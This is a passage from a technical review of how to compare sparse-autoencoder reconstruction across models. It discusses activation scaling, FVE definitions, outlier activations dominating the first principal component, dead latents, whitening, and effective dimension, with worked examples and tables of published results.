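Here $d$ is the number of entries in $x$, and $g$ is a learned list of multipliers, one for each entry. (This $g$ is unrelated to the shortfall.) Dividing $x$ by 3 also divides $\|x\|$ by 3, so the output is the same. Suppose training divides the token embeddings and everything the layers add to the stream by 3. Every layer then receives the same input as before. If the model also normalizes the stream before its final output, as GPT-2-style models do, its predictions don't change either, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

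Shrinking the stream at only one point changes the model's output, because whatever later layers add then makes up a larger part of the total. But the change may be small. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens, the model's output distribution changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths.

If a regularizer penalizes the raw size of activations, latents or errors, the model can easily lower its loss by shrinking them. Shrinking all three to a third of their size cuts an L1 penalty to a third and a squared error to a ninth, without making the activations easier to decompose.

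The safeguard in the Shakespeare experiment was only partial. Leaving out the coefficients, the experimenters' formula adds two terms for each autoencoder: $E/\|X\|$, the reconstruction loss divided by the norm of the activations, and $S$, the sparsity loss. They based both losses on an earlier Anthropic recipe that uses squared error and an L1 penalty. If the model multiplies its activations by $c$ and the autoencoder follows, the sum becomes

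$$\frac{c^2E}{c\|X\|}+cS=c\left(\frac{E}{\|X\|}+S\right)$$

The division cancels only one of the two factors of $c$ in the reconstruction term and leaves the factor in the sparsity term. Shrinking the activations to a third of their size would therefore still cut the whole penalty to a third. Removing the incentive to shrink activations would require dividing the squared error by $\|X\|^2$ and the sparsity loss by $\|X\|$.

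The experimenters report no activation norms, so it's unclear whether the regularized models' activations shrank. If they did, the main result would probably survive, because splice cost and L0 don't depend on scale and the experimenters swept the sparsity setting. A comparison at a single L1 coefficient would have been misleading, since the same coefficient acts more strongly on smaller activations and gives a lower L0. Their single learning rate may still have suited one scale better than the other.

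Some penalties don't depend on the scale of the activations. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses the Hoyer measure, which is based on the ratio $\|z\|_1/\|z\|_2$. Multiplying every latent by 3 triples both norms and leaves the ratio unchanged. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, keeps every latent between 0 and 1 and divides the squared error by the square of the layer's mean norm, which removes the scale from both terms. These modified autoencoders took longer to train and had slightly higher reconstruction loss.

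### What different normalizations preserve

Researchers usually deal with scale by normalizing activations before training the autoencoder. The simplest method divides every activation at a given layer by the same number. Lieberum and colleagues do this so that settings such as $\lambda$ and the bandwidth carry over between layers of Gemma 2, where raw norms vary by orders of magnitude. Using a single divisor preserves the angles between activations and their relative lengths. It also leaves FVE unchanged, and researchers can fold the divisor into the autoencoder's weights after training.

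A comparison still has to state which divisor it uses. Lieberum and colleagues scale activations so that their mean squared norm is 1, while Anthropic scales them so that their mean norm is $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries in an activation. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, so its activations would be about 48 times larger under Anthropic's convention, and an L1 coefficient would have to increase by the same factor to have the same effect.

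Normalizing activations to the same scale doesn't guarantee equal sparsity. Anthropic's normalization is meant to give $\lambda$ the same meaning across models of different sizes, but with $\lambda$ = 5 and the same dictionary size, L0 was 39 for a one-layer model's MLP activations, 70 for a four-layer model's MLP activations and 33 for the four-layer model's residual stream. Comparing dictionaries after normalization still requires sweeping $\lambda$ and matching L0.

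Dividing a model's activations by a single number does not undo changes in the relative strength of its features. It shouldn't, because those changes are part of the geometry being compared. They can have large effects on what a dictionary learns. Makelov and colleagues found that when two relevant attributes differed even slightly in magnitude, autoencoders tended to learn only the stronger one.

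Per-token normalization divides each activation by its own norm, so all activations have length 1. If an activation is an exact sum of 20 features, the normalized version is a sum of the same 20, each with its strength divided by the norm. But if every activation also contains the same constant offset, the offset's strength now varies from token to token, and the decoder's fixed bias can no longer reproduce it. FVE also changes, because variation in length no longer counts. The comparison then covers only the directions of the two models' activations.

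For models with RMSNorm, it may be better to compare how well dictionaries reconstruct the direction of activations, ignoring their length, since the layers use little besides direction. Naihin and Stambler partly do this. They keep the original activations as the target but let training decide how strongly a latent's activation depends on the input's norm, where 0 means no dependence and 1 means the usual dependence. Training set this value to about 0.26. Fixing it at 0 failed because the decoder still had to reconstruct activations at full length from a code with no direct information about length. Normalizing the target as well would avoid that failure. Their method lost its advantage in the deep layers of models that use LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the mean of the entries, so the argument for ignoring length is weaker there.

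Per-dimension standardization subtracts each entry's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which changes angles because it rescales some axes more than others. For example, if two features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), at right angles, and the two entries have standard deviations of 10 and 1, then standardization moves the features to (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), about 169 degrees apart. An exact sparse sum still uses the same features, but an encoder now has to separate features that interfere strongly. FVE also becomes the unweighted average of the entries' individual FVEs, so an entry that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a lot. Whitening changes the activations further by also removing correlations between entries.

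Papers don't always make their scaling method clear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes folding "the mean and the standard deviation" of a sample of activations into the autoencoder's weights after training. This could mean one standard deviation for the whole layer or one for each entry, and only scaling by a single standard deviation preserves angles.

### Tokens of unequal length

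Two models with the same average activation scale may still differ in how activation lengths vary across tokens. The standard FVE sums squared errors over all tokens before dividing. If one token's activation is ten times as long as another's and both reconstructions have the same proportional error, the longer one contributes a hundred times as much squared error.

One can also define FVE using the mean of the per-token unexplained fractions, which gives every token equal weight. Another option is to measure each activation's squared length from zero instead of from the mean activation. This raises FVE for the same reconstructions, and raises it most when the activations share a large offset.

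In a two-token example, model A's activations are (10, 0) and (0, 2), and model B's are (6, 0) and (0, 6). In both models, the autoencoder returns 90% of the first activation and zero for the second. The squared errors are 1 and 4 in A, and 0.36 and 36 in B.

| Definition of FVE | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total error divided by total squared distance from the mean | 0.90 | −0.01 |
| Total error divided by total squared length | 0.95 | 0.50 |
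| Mean over tokens of each token's own fraction, measured from zero | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The directions and the proportional errors are the same in both models, but under the standard definition (top row), A looks almost perfectly reconstructed and B looks slightly worse than if the autoencoder had always returned the mean. If a training method made token norms more unequal, and the autoencoder reconstructed long activations better than short ones, the measured frontier would improve without any change in the features. The token-by-token average avoids this, but it gives a lot of weight to errors on very short activations, which may matter little.

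Activations with large norms can also take up more of the dictionary. Naihin and Stambler trained standard autoencoders on Qwen3-8B with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so tokens with large norms can get a disproportionate share of the active latents. They compared a standard autoencoder's dictionary with that of an autoencoder less sensitive to norm. The standard autoencoder's latents with no counterpart in the other dictionary had 86% of their activations on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms.

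On that quarter of tokens, they report an FVE of −184 for the standard autoencoder, whose overall FVE is 0.77. They explain that the −184 is relative to the variance within the quarter, which is small compared with the overall variance. Even so, the two figures probably come from different samples of tokens or different ways of averaging. For both to hold on the same tokens, the variance within the quarter would have to be less than 0.5% of the overall variance, so the longest activations would have to be almost identical to one another. The autoencoder's reconstructions of these activations were also 9.5 times too long, and errors that large on a quarter of the tokens would push the overall FVE far below zero.

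## What happens when training creates or removes outlier activations?

In some models, a few tokens, often at the start of the text, have activation vectors so large that they account for nearly all the variance an autoencoder has to explain. These vectors are large because a few of their entries have extremely large values, called massive activations. Delisle and Tan, drawing on earlier work, trace massive activations to the MLPs of early layers. Tokens with massive activations act as attention sinks, meaning that later layers attend heavily to them almost regardless of the text's content.

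A few outlier tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose 1% of tokens are shifted by 1,000 units along one direction, and the variance in all other directions adds up to 500. The variance along the direction of the shift is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900, which is 95% of the total. That direction is therefore the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most.

Training creates outlier activations in Pythia-160M. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component carried 5% of the variance in the trained model's token embeddings, 21% after layer 1 and 93% after layer 3. In three copies of the model with random weights, it carried about 5% or less at every layer. A comparison of trained and untrained models therefore also compares a model that has outliers with one that doesn't.

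### How one direction dominates the score

The error $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the sum of a part along PC1, $e_1$, and a part at right angles to it, $e_\perp$. By Pythagoras' theorem, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of $e$. The total variance $V$ splits in the same way, into $w_1V$ along PC1 and $(1-w_1)V$ in all other directions, where $w_1$ is PC1's share. This gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_1\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e_\perp\|^2}{V} = w_1\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_1\|^2}{w_1V} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_\perp\|^2}{(1-w_1)V}$$

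The two fractions on the right are the FVU along PC1 and the FVU outside it, which Delisle and Tan call content FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

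This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models they checked, four of which are shown in the table. The autoencoders are all TopK, with $k$ = 64 and four times as many latents as the activation has entries.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
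| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

Of the nine models, Qwen-2.5-7B has the best total score and the worst content score. Pythia-70M has the best content score but ranks seventh on total score. Both scores are computed from the same reconstructions, so the rankings differ only because the content score excludes PC1.

The same reversal can happen between two versions of one model. Suppose model A has a PC1 share of 0.95 and a content FVU of 0.20, while model B has a PC1 share of 0.20 and a content FVU of 0.15. If we neglect the error along PC1, A's total FVU is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, and B's is 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12. A's FVE is therefore 99% and B's is 88%, although B is reconstructed better outside PC1. An autoencoder that reconstructed only PC1 in A and returned the mean in every other direction would still have an FVE of 95%.

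Outliers also flatten the frontier. If content FVU falls from 0.30 to 0.10 as L0 rises, A's FVE rises from 98.5% to 99.5% and B's from 76% to 92%. These ranges don't overlap, so we can't measure the horizontal gap between the curves, which is the difference in L0 at equal FVE.

This problem mostly doesn't affect comparisons between dictionaries trained on the same activations, because $w_1$ is the same for all of them. Delisle and Tan tested four Gemma Scope autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with L0 between 38 and 82 and two dictionary sizes. Content FVU was 1.246 times total FVU for all four. At layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the ratio was 1.555 for all four autoencoders tested. Using total FVU can therefore change the ranking of models, but not of dictionaries at a given layer.

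When PC1's share is close to 1, a slight change in it has a large relative effect on total FVU. If the share rises from 0.96 to 0.97 while content FVU stays at 0.14, total FVU falls by a quarter, from 0.0056 to 0.0042. If massive activations remained in the data, such a shift might partly explain why Elimadi's robust model is reconstructed better. Reporting content FVU for both models would show whether it does.

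The length of the text samples also matters, because an outlier at the start of each sample makes up a larger share of the tokens when samples are short. Delisle and Tan evaluated one published autoencoder for Pythia-160M and found an FVE of 97.6% on 128-token samples and 88.1% on 2,049-token samples. Content FVU changed much less, improving from 0.194 on the short samples to 0.178 on the long ones.

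### A vision model with and without registers

DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, is a real case where a change in training removes the outliers. Vision transformers reuse some uninformative background patches for internal computation, and those patches develop very large norms, according to earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite. Training the model with extra tokens, called registers, gives it somewhere else to hold intermediate results. Delisle and Tan compared the standard DINOv2-base with a version trained with four registers.

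They also tested two versions that keep the standard model's weights but add a register token at test time. One redirects the output of the 2 MLP neurons most active on high-norm patches into this token, and the other does the same with the top 50. For each version, they trained BatchTopK autoencoders on patch activations after layer 8, with 6,144 latents and a mean L0 of 32. The table gives averages over three random starts.

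| Version | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Test-time register, 2 neurons | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Test-time register, 50 neurons | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

Measured by content FVU, the model trained with registers is harder to reconstruct than the standard model, with 28% more left unexplained. Comparing FVE alone would misleadingly suggest that training with registers badly damaged decomposability, since FVE falls from 98.7% to 57.2% and the unexplained fraction is 33 times larger.

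Most of the remaining gap probably comes from removing the outliers rather than from other effects of training with registers, because the 50-neuron version has the same weights as the standard model yet shows 87% of the increase in content FVU. High-norm patches may also vary a lot in a few directions besides PC1, in a repetitive way that is easy to reconstruct. Removing this variation would leave mostly variance that is harder to reconstruct, which could explain the increase. Measuring content FVU only on patches with ordinary norms, in both models, would test this.

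The experiment also covers only one layer and one L0, so it compares single points rather than whole frontiers. The training patches came from only 512 images, with 256 patches per image. If the batch size was 4,096, as it was for the language models, each patch appeared about 300 times during training. The autoencoders may have partly memorized the patches, perhaps more in some versions than in others.

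### Outlier dimensions and dead latents

Massive activations affect a few tokens, but some models have activation entries that are large on every token. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, call these dimension-level outliers. An entry that is always near 1,000 adds almost nothing to the variance used in FVU, which is measured around the mean. It can still lower a model's measured frontier by leaving much of the dictionary dead.

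The problem starts before any training. A latent's input is the product of its encoder weights $w_i$ and the activation, and it splits into a constant and a varying part:

$$w_i\cdot x = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, and the biases start at zero. Suppose one entry of the activation is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large entry gets a constant +10 from it and fires on every token, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. ReLU outputs zero for the second latent on every token, so its encoder weights receive no gradient and can't improve.

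Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. If encoder weights start as random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the constant part is roughly normally distributed across latents, with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The varying part has a typical standard deviation of $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ across tokens. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, its largest value is about $C$ = 4.26 standard deviations. A latent is therefore dead if its constant part is below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ removes $d$, and the expected share of dead latents is

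$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The condition is stricter for a TopK autoencoder, because a latent must also be among the $k$ largest on at least one token. For a dictionary of $n$ latents, the approximate formula becomes $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, where $t_k$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $k/n$. With $k$ = 64 and $n$ = 8,192, $t_k$ is 2.42.

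| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never among the 64 largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | formula unreliable |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

As $\gamma$ grows, the middle column approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. The right-hand column approaches 99.2%, the value it would reach if the same 64 latents were selected on every token.

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genome models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents at the start of training was 0.82 for latents that never rose above zero and 0.89 for latents that never entered the top $k$. They fitted no parameters to the data, which makes the result more convincing. The predicted share of dead latents is too high when activations have heavy tails, because a rare, very large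 value can activate a latent that would otherwise count as dead.

Simon and colleagues normalized each token before measuring $\gamma$, because differences in length between tokens inflate $\sigma$ without affecting which latents win. Without this step, the correlation between $\gamma$ and dead latents across the layers of the vision model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, so layers with more dead latents appeared to have milder outliers.

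Training can revive dead latents, but slowly. Those that lose the TopK competition usually recover within about 200,000 steps, as the winning latents shrink. Those stuck below zero recover only when the autoencoder's bias learns the mean, and a large mean takes longer to learn. On synthetic data with $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias had learned about 99% of the mean after 200,000 steps. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had learned only 50% to 70% after two million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead. In three real models with severe outliers, the bias had learned less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps.

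Two models' dictionaries can therefore be the same size but have very different numbers of working latents. With identical settings, Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents in GPT-2 and 72% in AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. When Delisle and Tan halved their GPT-2 dictionary from 3,072 latents to 1,536, content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.176. A training method that raised $\gamma$ enough to kill half the latents might therefore increase a model's content FVU by about 18% without changing its features.

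How often this happens is unknown, since Simon and colleagues compared different models and layers, not differently trained versions of the same model. But it is easy to check by calculating $\gamma$ before training any autoencoder and counting the dead latents afterwards.

Mean-centering prevents most of the damage. It subtracts the mean activation before encoding, or equivalently starts the autoencoder's bias at the mean, so it adds almost no computation. In the protein model ESM3, it reduced dead latents at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero, and in AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. An ESM3 dictionary with 2,048 latents and mean-centering captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an ordinary dictionary four times as large.

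The exception was Evo1, a genome model, where 73% of latents were dead at the start even after centering. Four of its 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so TopK can select only latents aligned with those four. Centering doesn't remove massive activations either. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before training all their language-model autoencoders, and PC1 still dominated.

### Comparing the remedies for PC1

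Reporting content FVU is the easiest remedy, since it requires no new training and works with any existing autoencoder. But it doesn't undo the effect of outliers on what the autoencoder learned. On GPT-2's large-norm tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents had directions at least partly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for anything else. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 27 of the 64 were partly aligned with PC1 even on ordinary tokens. A model with strong outliers can therefore have a worse content FVU if its autoencoder had less capacity left for content.

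Delisle and Tan address this with a PC1 bypass, which subtracts each activation's component along PC1 before training the autoencoder and adds the component back to the reconstruction. At $k$ = 64, the bypass reduced content FVU by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other eight models. Splice cost fell by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 11% or less in the others.

Bypass uses one extra number per token, the coefficient of PC1, and a fair comparison should count it. When Delisle and Tan reduced $k$ to 63 to compensate, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 99% of its improvement and three other models kept 68% to 80%. The main drawback of bypass is that it requires retraining. In DINOv2, bypass lowered the standard model's content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333, so lost capacity doesn't explain why the version with registers scores worse.

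Another approach is to drop the outlier tokens, but whether a simple rule works depends on the model. Dropping the first token reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and it left Qwen-2.5-7B above 99%. Even in Llama, it worked only when the text began with the usual start-of-text token. Without that token, dropping the first position still left PC1 with 91% of the variance. If fine-tuning moved a model's outliers to other positions, the same rule would remove the outliers from one model and not the other.

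Filtering by norm is more reliable. The published Qwen Scope autoencoders for Qwen3-8B were trained without extreme-norm activations. At layer 7, excluding the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms from the evaluation reduced PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. On the remaining tokens, one autoencoder had a total FVU of 0.240 and a content FVU of 0.247. On all tokens, its total FVU was 1.02, slightly worse than always returning the mean, because it had never learned to reconstruct the outliers.

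Whitening rescales every principal component to the same variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, calculate the components' directions $E$ and variances $D$, and transform each activation by

$$z = D^{-1/2}E^\top(x-\mu)$$

with a small constant added to the variances to avoid dividing by zero. The autoencoder encodes and decodes in the whitened space, and the inverse transformation then restores the original scale.

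On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, whitening lowered explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794 for TopK autoencoders and from 0.813 to 0.772 for ReLU ones. But for both types, it raised accuracy at identifying a property of the text from a single latent from about 75% to 81%. On two tests of whether latents separate concepts cleanly, ReLU autoencoders improved greatly and TopK ones showed no significant change. Sarawatula and Klindt used the same sparsity penalties with and without whitening. Since whitening changes the scale of the code, some of the ReLU gain may come from a different L0.

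Delisle and Tan compared all these approaches, giving each a total of 64 coefficients per token. The table shows results on all tokens, averaged over three random starts. Loss is the subject model's cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Training method | GPT-2 total FVU | GPT-2 content FVU | GPT-2 loss | Qwen-2.5-7B total FVU | Qwen-2.5-7B content FVU | Qwen-2.5-7B loss |
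|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0043 | 0.137 | 4.11 | 0.0004 | 0.323 | 2.50 |
| PC1 bypass | 0.0043 | 0.134 | 4.12 | 0.0002 | 0.202 | 2.47 |
| Without extreme-norm tokens | 3.53 | 76.9 | 5.32 | 0.315 | 253 | 2.87 |
| Whitening | 0.0049 | 0.134 | 4.14 | 0.0010 | 0.196 | 2.46 |

The autoencoders trained without extreme-norm tokens fail because the evaluation includes those tokens. When Delisle and Tan left them out of the evaluation too, GPT-2's content FVU was 0.134, about as good as with bypass. In Qwen-2.5-7B it was 0.343, worse than the standard autoencoder's 0.278 on the same tokens.

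Bypass seems the best choice for comparing two models when a few tokens put most of the variance on PC1, because it keeps every token and leaves the rest of the geometry unchanged. Whitening does about as well on content FVU, but it gives every model the same variance in every direction. This removes the outliers, but also real differences in how training distributed variance, and it gives noisy directions the same weight as informative ones. Whitening is most clearly useful for activations like Evo1's, where it reduced dead latents at the start of training to zero.

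### When the model needs PC1

Excluding PC1 from the score makes sense only if little of the content an analyst wants to decompose lies along it. Even then, the model could still use PC1. Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 coefficient with the overall average and measured the loss, then repeated the test using the average for the token's position in the text.

| Model | Unedited loss | Overall average | Average for the position |
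|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Removing a random direction changed the loss by only about 0.01, so these models depend on PC1 specifically. In GPT-2 and Llama, a PC1 value predicted from position alone is enough to restore the loss, which suggests that the model mainly needs a large value at the start of the text. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 has to vary in ways that position doesn't predict. This fits the finding that dropping the first token didn't remove the outliers in these two models.

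PC1 contains little information about the topic or tone of a text. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on four tasks, including sentiment and news topics. Removing PC1 from the activations changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in all eight models. But removing it made some other quantities harder to predict. In Gemma 2 9B, a linear model explained 97% of the variation in log token position from full activations and 68% without PC1.

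An analyst studying how a model processes sentiment could therefore exclude PC1 from the score, but one studying attention sinks or position could not. In either case, an analyst using bypass has to add PC1 back before measuring splice cost, or the subject model will fail for reasons unrelated to the autoencoder.

A model without outliers still has a PC1, which may be an ordinary feature. In DINOv2 with registers, PC1 carries only 4% of the variance, and nothing suggests that it has a special role. Excluding it raises the FVU only from 0.428 to 0.441, so excluding PC1 from both models does little harm in this case. If PC1 carried 20% or 30% of the variance, the decision to exclude it would matter more. Recalculating that share without the largest-norm activations would show whether outliers are responsible for it.

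Training can also move PC1's function into activations that the comparison excludes. Delisle and Tan's DINOv2 autoencoders take only patch activations as input, not register tokens. Total and content FVU therefore both omit any intermediate results that the model now stores in its registers, but they include the standard model's equivalents, which are still in the patches.

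## How can models of different dimension be compared?

Even outside PC1, one model's variance may spread over more directions than another's. This affects the curves because a fixed number of latents covers a larger fraction of a small space than of a large one, whether or not the activations have sparse structure.

An activation's nominal dimension is the number of entries in its vector, which is 512 in Pythia-70M and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. Its effective dimension is the number of directions that carry an appreciable share of the variance. Comparisons of training methods mostly use models with the same architecture, so the nominal dimensions match, but the effective dimensions may differ. Studies of model size have to account for differences in both.

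### Measuring effective dimension

A common measure is the participation ratio. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, define it from the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal components (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix):

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $r$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is $r$. Directions with very little variance barely change it, and multiplying every activation by a constant doesn't change it at all. But a single direction with 95% of the variance keeps the ratio below 1.11 however many other directions the model uses, so models with massive activations need a separate calculation that excludes the first principal component.

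The measured ratio is too low when the sample is small. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the bias. If the researcher records every entry of each activation, it reduces to

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}} + \frac{1}{P}$$

where $P$ is the number of activations. A true ratio of 400 would come out as about 286 with 1,000 activations and 398 with 100,000. The bias arises from terms that multiply an activation by itself, and their corrected estimator leaves those terms out.

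Bereska and colleagues point out that the participation ratio counts significant dimensions, not how many features share them, so it doesn't measure superposition. A model could fill 200 dimensions evenly with 200 features at right angles or with 1,000 overlapping ones, and the ratio would be 200 in both cases.

### How compression raises FVE without sparse structure

Suppose a model's activations are Gaussian (normally distributed along every direction) and their variance is spread evenly over $r$ directions. None of these directions is special, so a dictionary has no features to find. A fixed set of $k$ principal components explains $k/r$ of the variance. With $k$ = 50, that is 12.5% at $r$ = 400 and 25% at $r$ = 200.

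An autoencoder can do much better, because it can use different latents for each activation. It could have two latents for each principal component, one for positive values and one for negative, and keep the 50 largest. When $r$ is large, this explains approximately

$$\mathrm{FVE} \approx q + 2t\,\varphi(t), \qquad q = \frac{k}{r}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $t$ is the size that a standard normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability $q$.

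| Effective dimension $r$ | 50 fixed components | 50 largest components for each activation |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 6% | 32% |
| 400 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 72% |
| 100 | 50% | 93% |

A regularizer that compressed these activations from 400 directions into 200 would therefore raise FVE from 50% to 72% without creating any sparse features. This may partly explain the improvement in Elimadi's robust model.

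An analyst would need fewer latents to describe the compressed activations, so the activations are more decomposable in the narrow sense. But the latents would be arbitrary, because any other 200 orthogonal directions spanning the same space would explain the same 72%. There would be no reason to expect a particular latent to mean anything.

The effect is strongest at high L0. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder can learn the $k$ directions with the most variance, and that this solution becomes more competitive as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, they saw many densely active latents starting at about $k = 256$, and especially at $k = 512$.

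### What to hold fixed when widths differ

If two models have different nominal dimensions, researchers must decide which autoencoder settings count as equal. They can give both dictionaries the same number of latents or the same expansion factor, which is the number of latents divided by the activation's dimension. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses 16,384 latents by default for each of its three base models. Delisle and Tan use an expansion factor of 4, so Pythia-70M gets 2,048 latents and Pythia-6.9B gets 16,384.

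Researchers can also match sparsity by L0 itself, by L0 divided by the activation's dimension, or by L0 divided by dictionary size. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) plots explained variance against the last of these for several Pythia and OLMo models. This rule allows a larger dictionary a larger L0, even on the same model. The study trains Pythia-160M dictionaries with 8,192 and 24,576 latents, so matching them at 0.2% gives an L0 of about 16 for the smaller and 49 for the larger.

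Results for GPT-2 give an idea of how much these choices matter. When Delisle and Tan doubled the dictionary from 3,072 latents to 6,144, content FVU fell by 12%, from 0.149 to 0.131. When they instead doubled $k$ from 64 to 128, it fell by 24%, to 0.113. Suppose a model B has activations twice as long as GPT-2's and a content FVU of 0.165 with GPT-2's original settings. If the same percentages apply to B, its content FVU compares with GPT-2's 0.149 as follows.

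| Matching rule | B's latents | B's L0 | B's content FVU | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dictionary size, same L0 | 3,072 | 64 | 0.165 | GPT-2 |
| Same expansion factor, same L0 | 6,144 | 64 | 0.145 | B, narrowly |
| Same dictionary size, same L0 per dimension | 3,072 | 128 | 0.126 | B |
| Same expansion factor, same L0 per dimension | 6,144 | 128 | 0.110 | B |

Matching L0 seems best for most purposes, because L0 is the number of latents an analyst has to read for each token. Dividing L0 by nominal dimension properly corrects for the larger space only if effective dimension grows in proportion, which is rarely known. It is also unclear whether the dictionaries should have the same number of latents or the same ratio of latents to model width, because nobody knows how many features each model represents, and that number need not be proportional to width. A conclusion that holds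 under both rules is therefore much more convincing than one that holds under only one.

Training length raises the same problem. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs to converge grows roughly as the 0.6 power of dictionary size for GPT-2 Small and the 0.65 power for GPT-4. A dictionary eight times larger would then need 3.5 to 3.9 times as many tokens. Delisle and Tan used 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations for every model, so the autoencoder for Pythia-6.9B may be further from convergence than the one for Pythia-70M. Matching compute instead would make this worse, because the encoder's compute per activation is proportional to the activation's dimension times the number of latents. That product is 64 times greater for Pythia-6.9B, so its autoencoder would train on only 1/64 as many activations.

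### Results for subject models of different sizes

Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error at $k$ = 32. The larger models' error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, so a bigger dictionary helps the smaller models proportionally more.

*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for three published autoencoders, with lower error for larger language models. But the autoencoders weren't matched for sparsity, and the paper attributes the ranking to this. The share of latents active was 0.00026% for Pythia-70M, 0.0039% for GPT-2 Small and 0.03% for Gemma 2 2B. These percentages look too small, since 0.00026% is less than one latent in any dictionary with fewer than about 385,000 latents. Even if the percent signs are a mistake, the smallest and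 largest shares differ by a factor of more than 100, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) later studied layers within a model in *The Geometric Wall*, using 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they fitted an exponent for how quickly error falls as the dictionary grows, and compared it with the geometry of the layer's activations. Their geometric measures included curvature, which is how far the activations depart from a flat surface, and intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position locally. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although points spread evenly around it have a participation ratio of 2.

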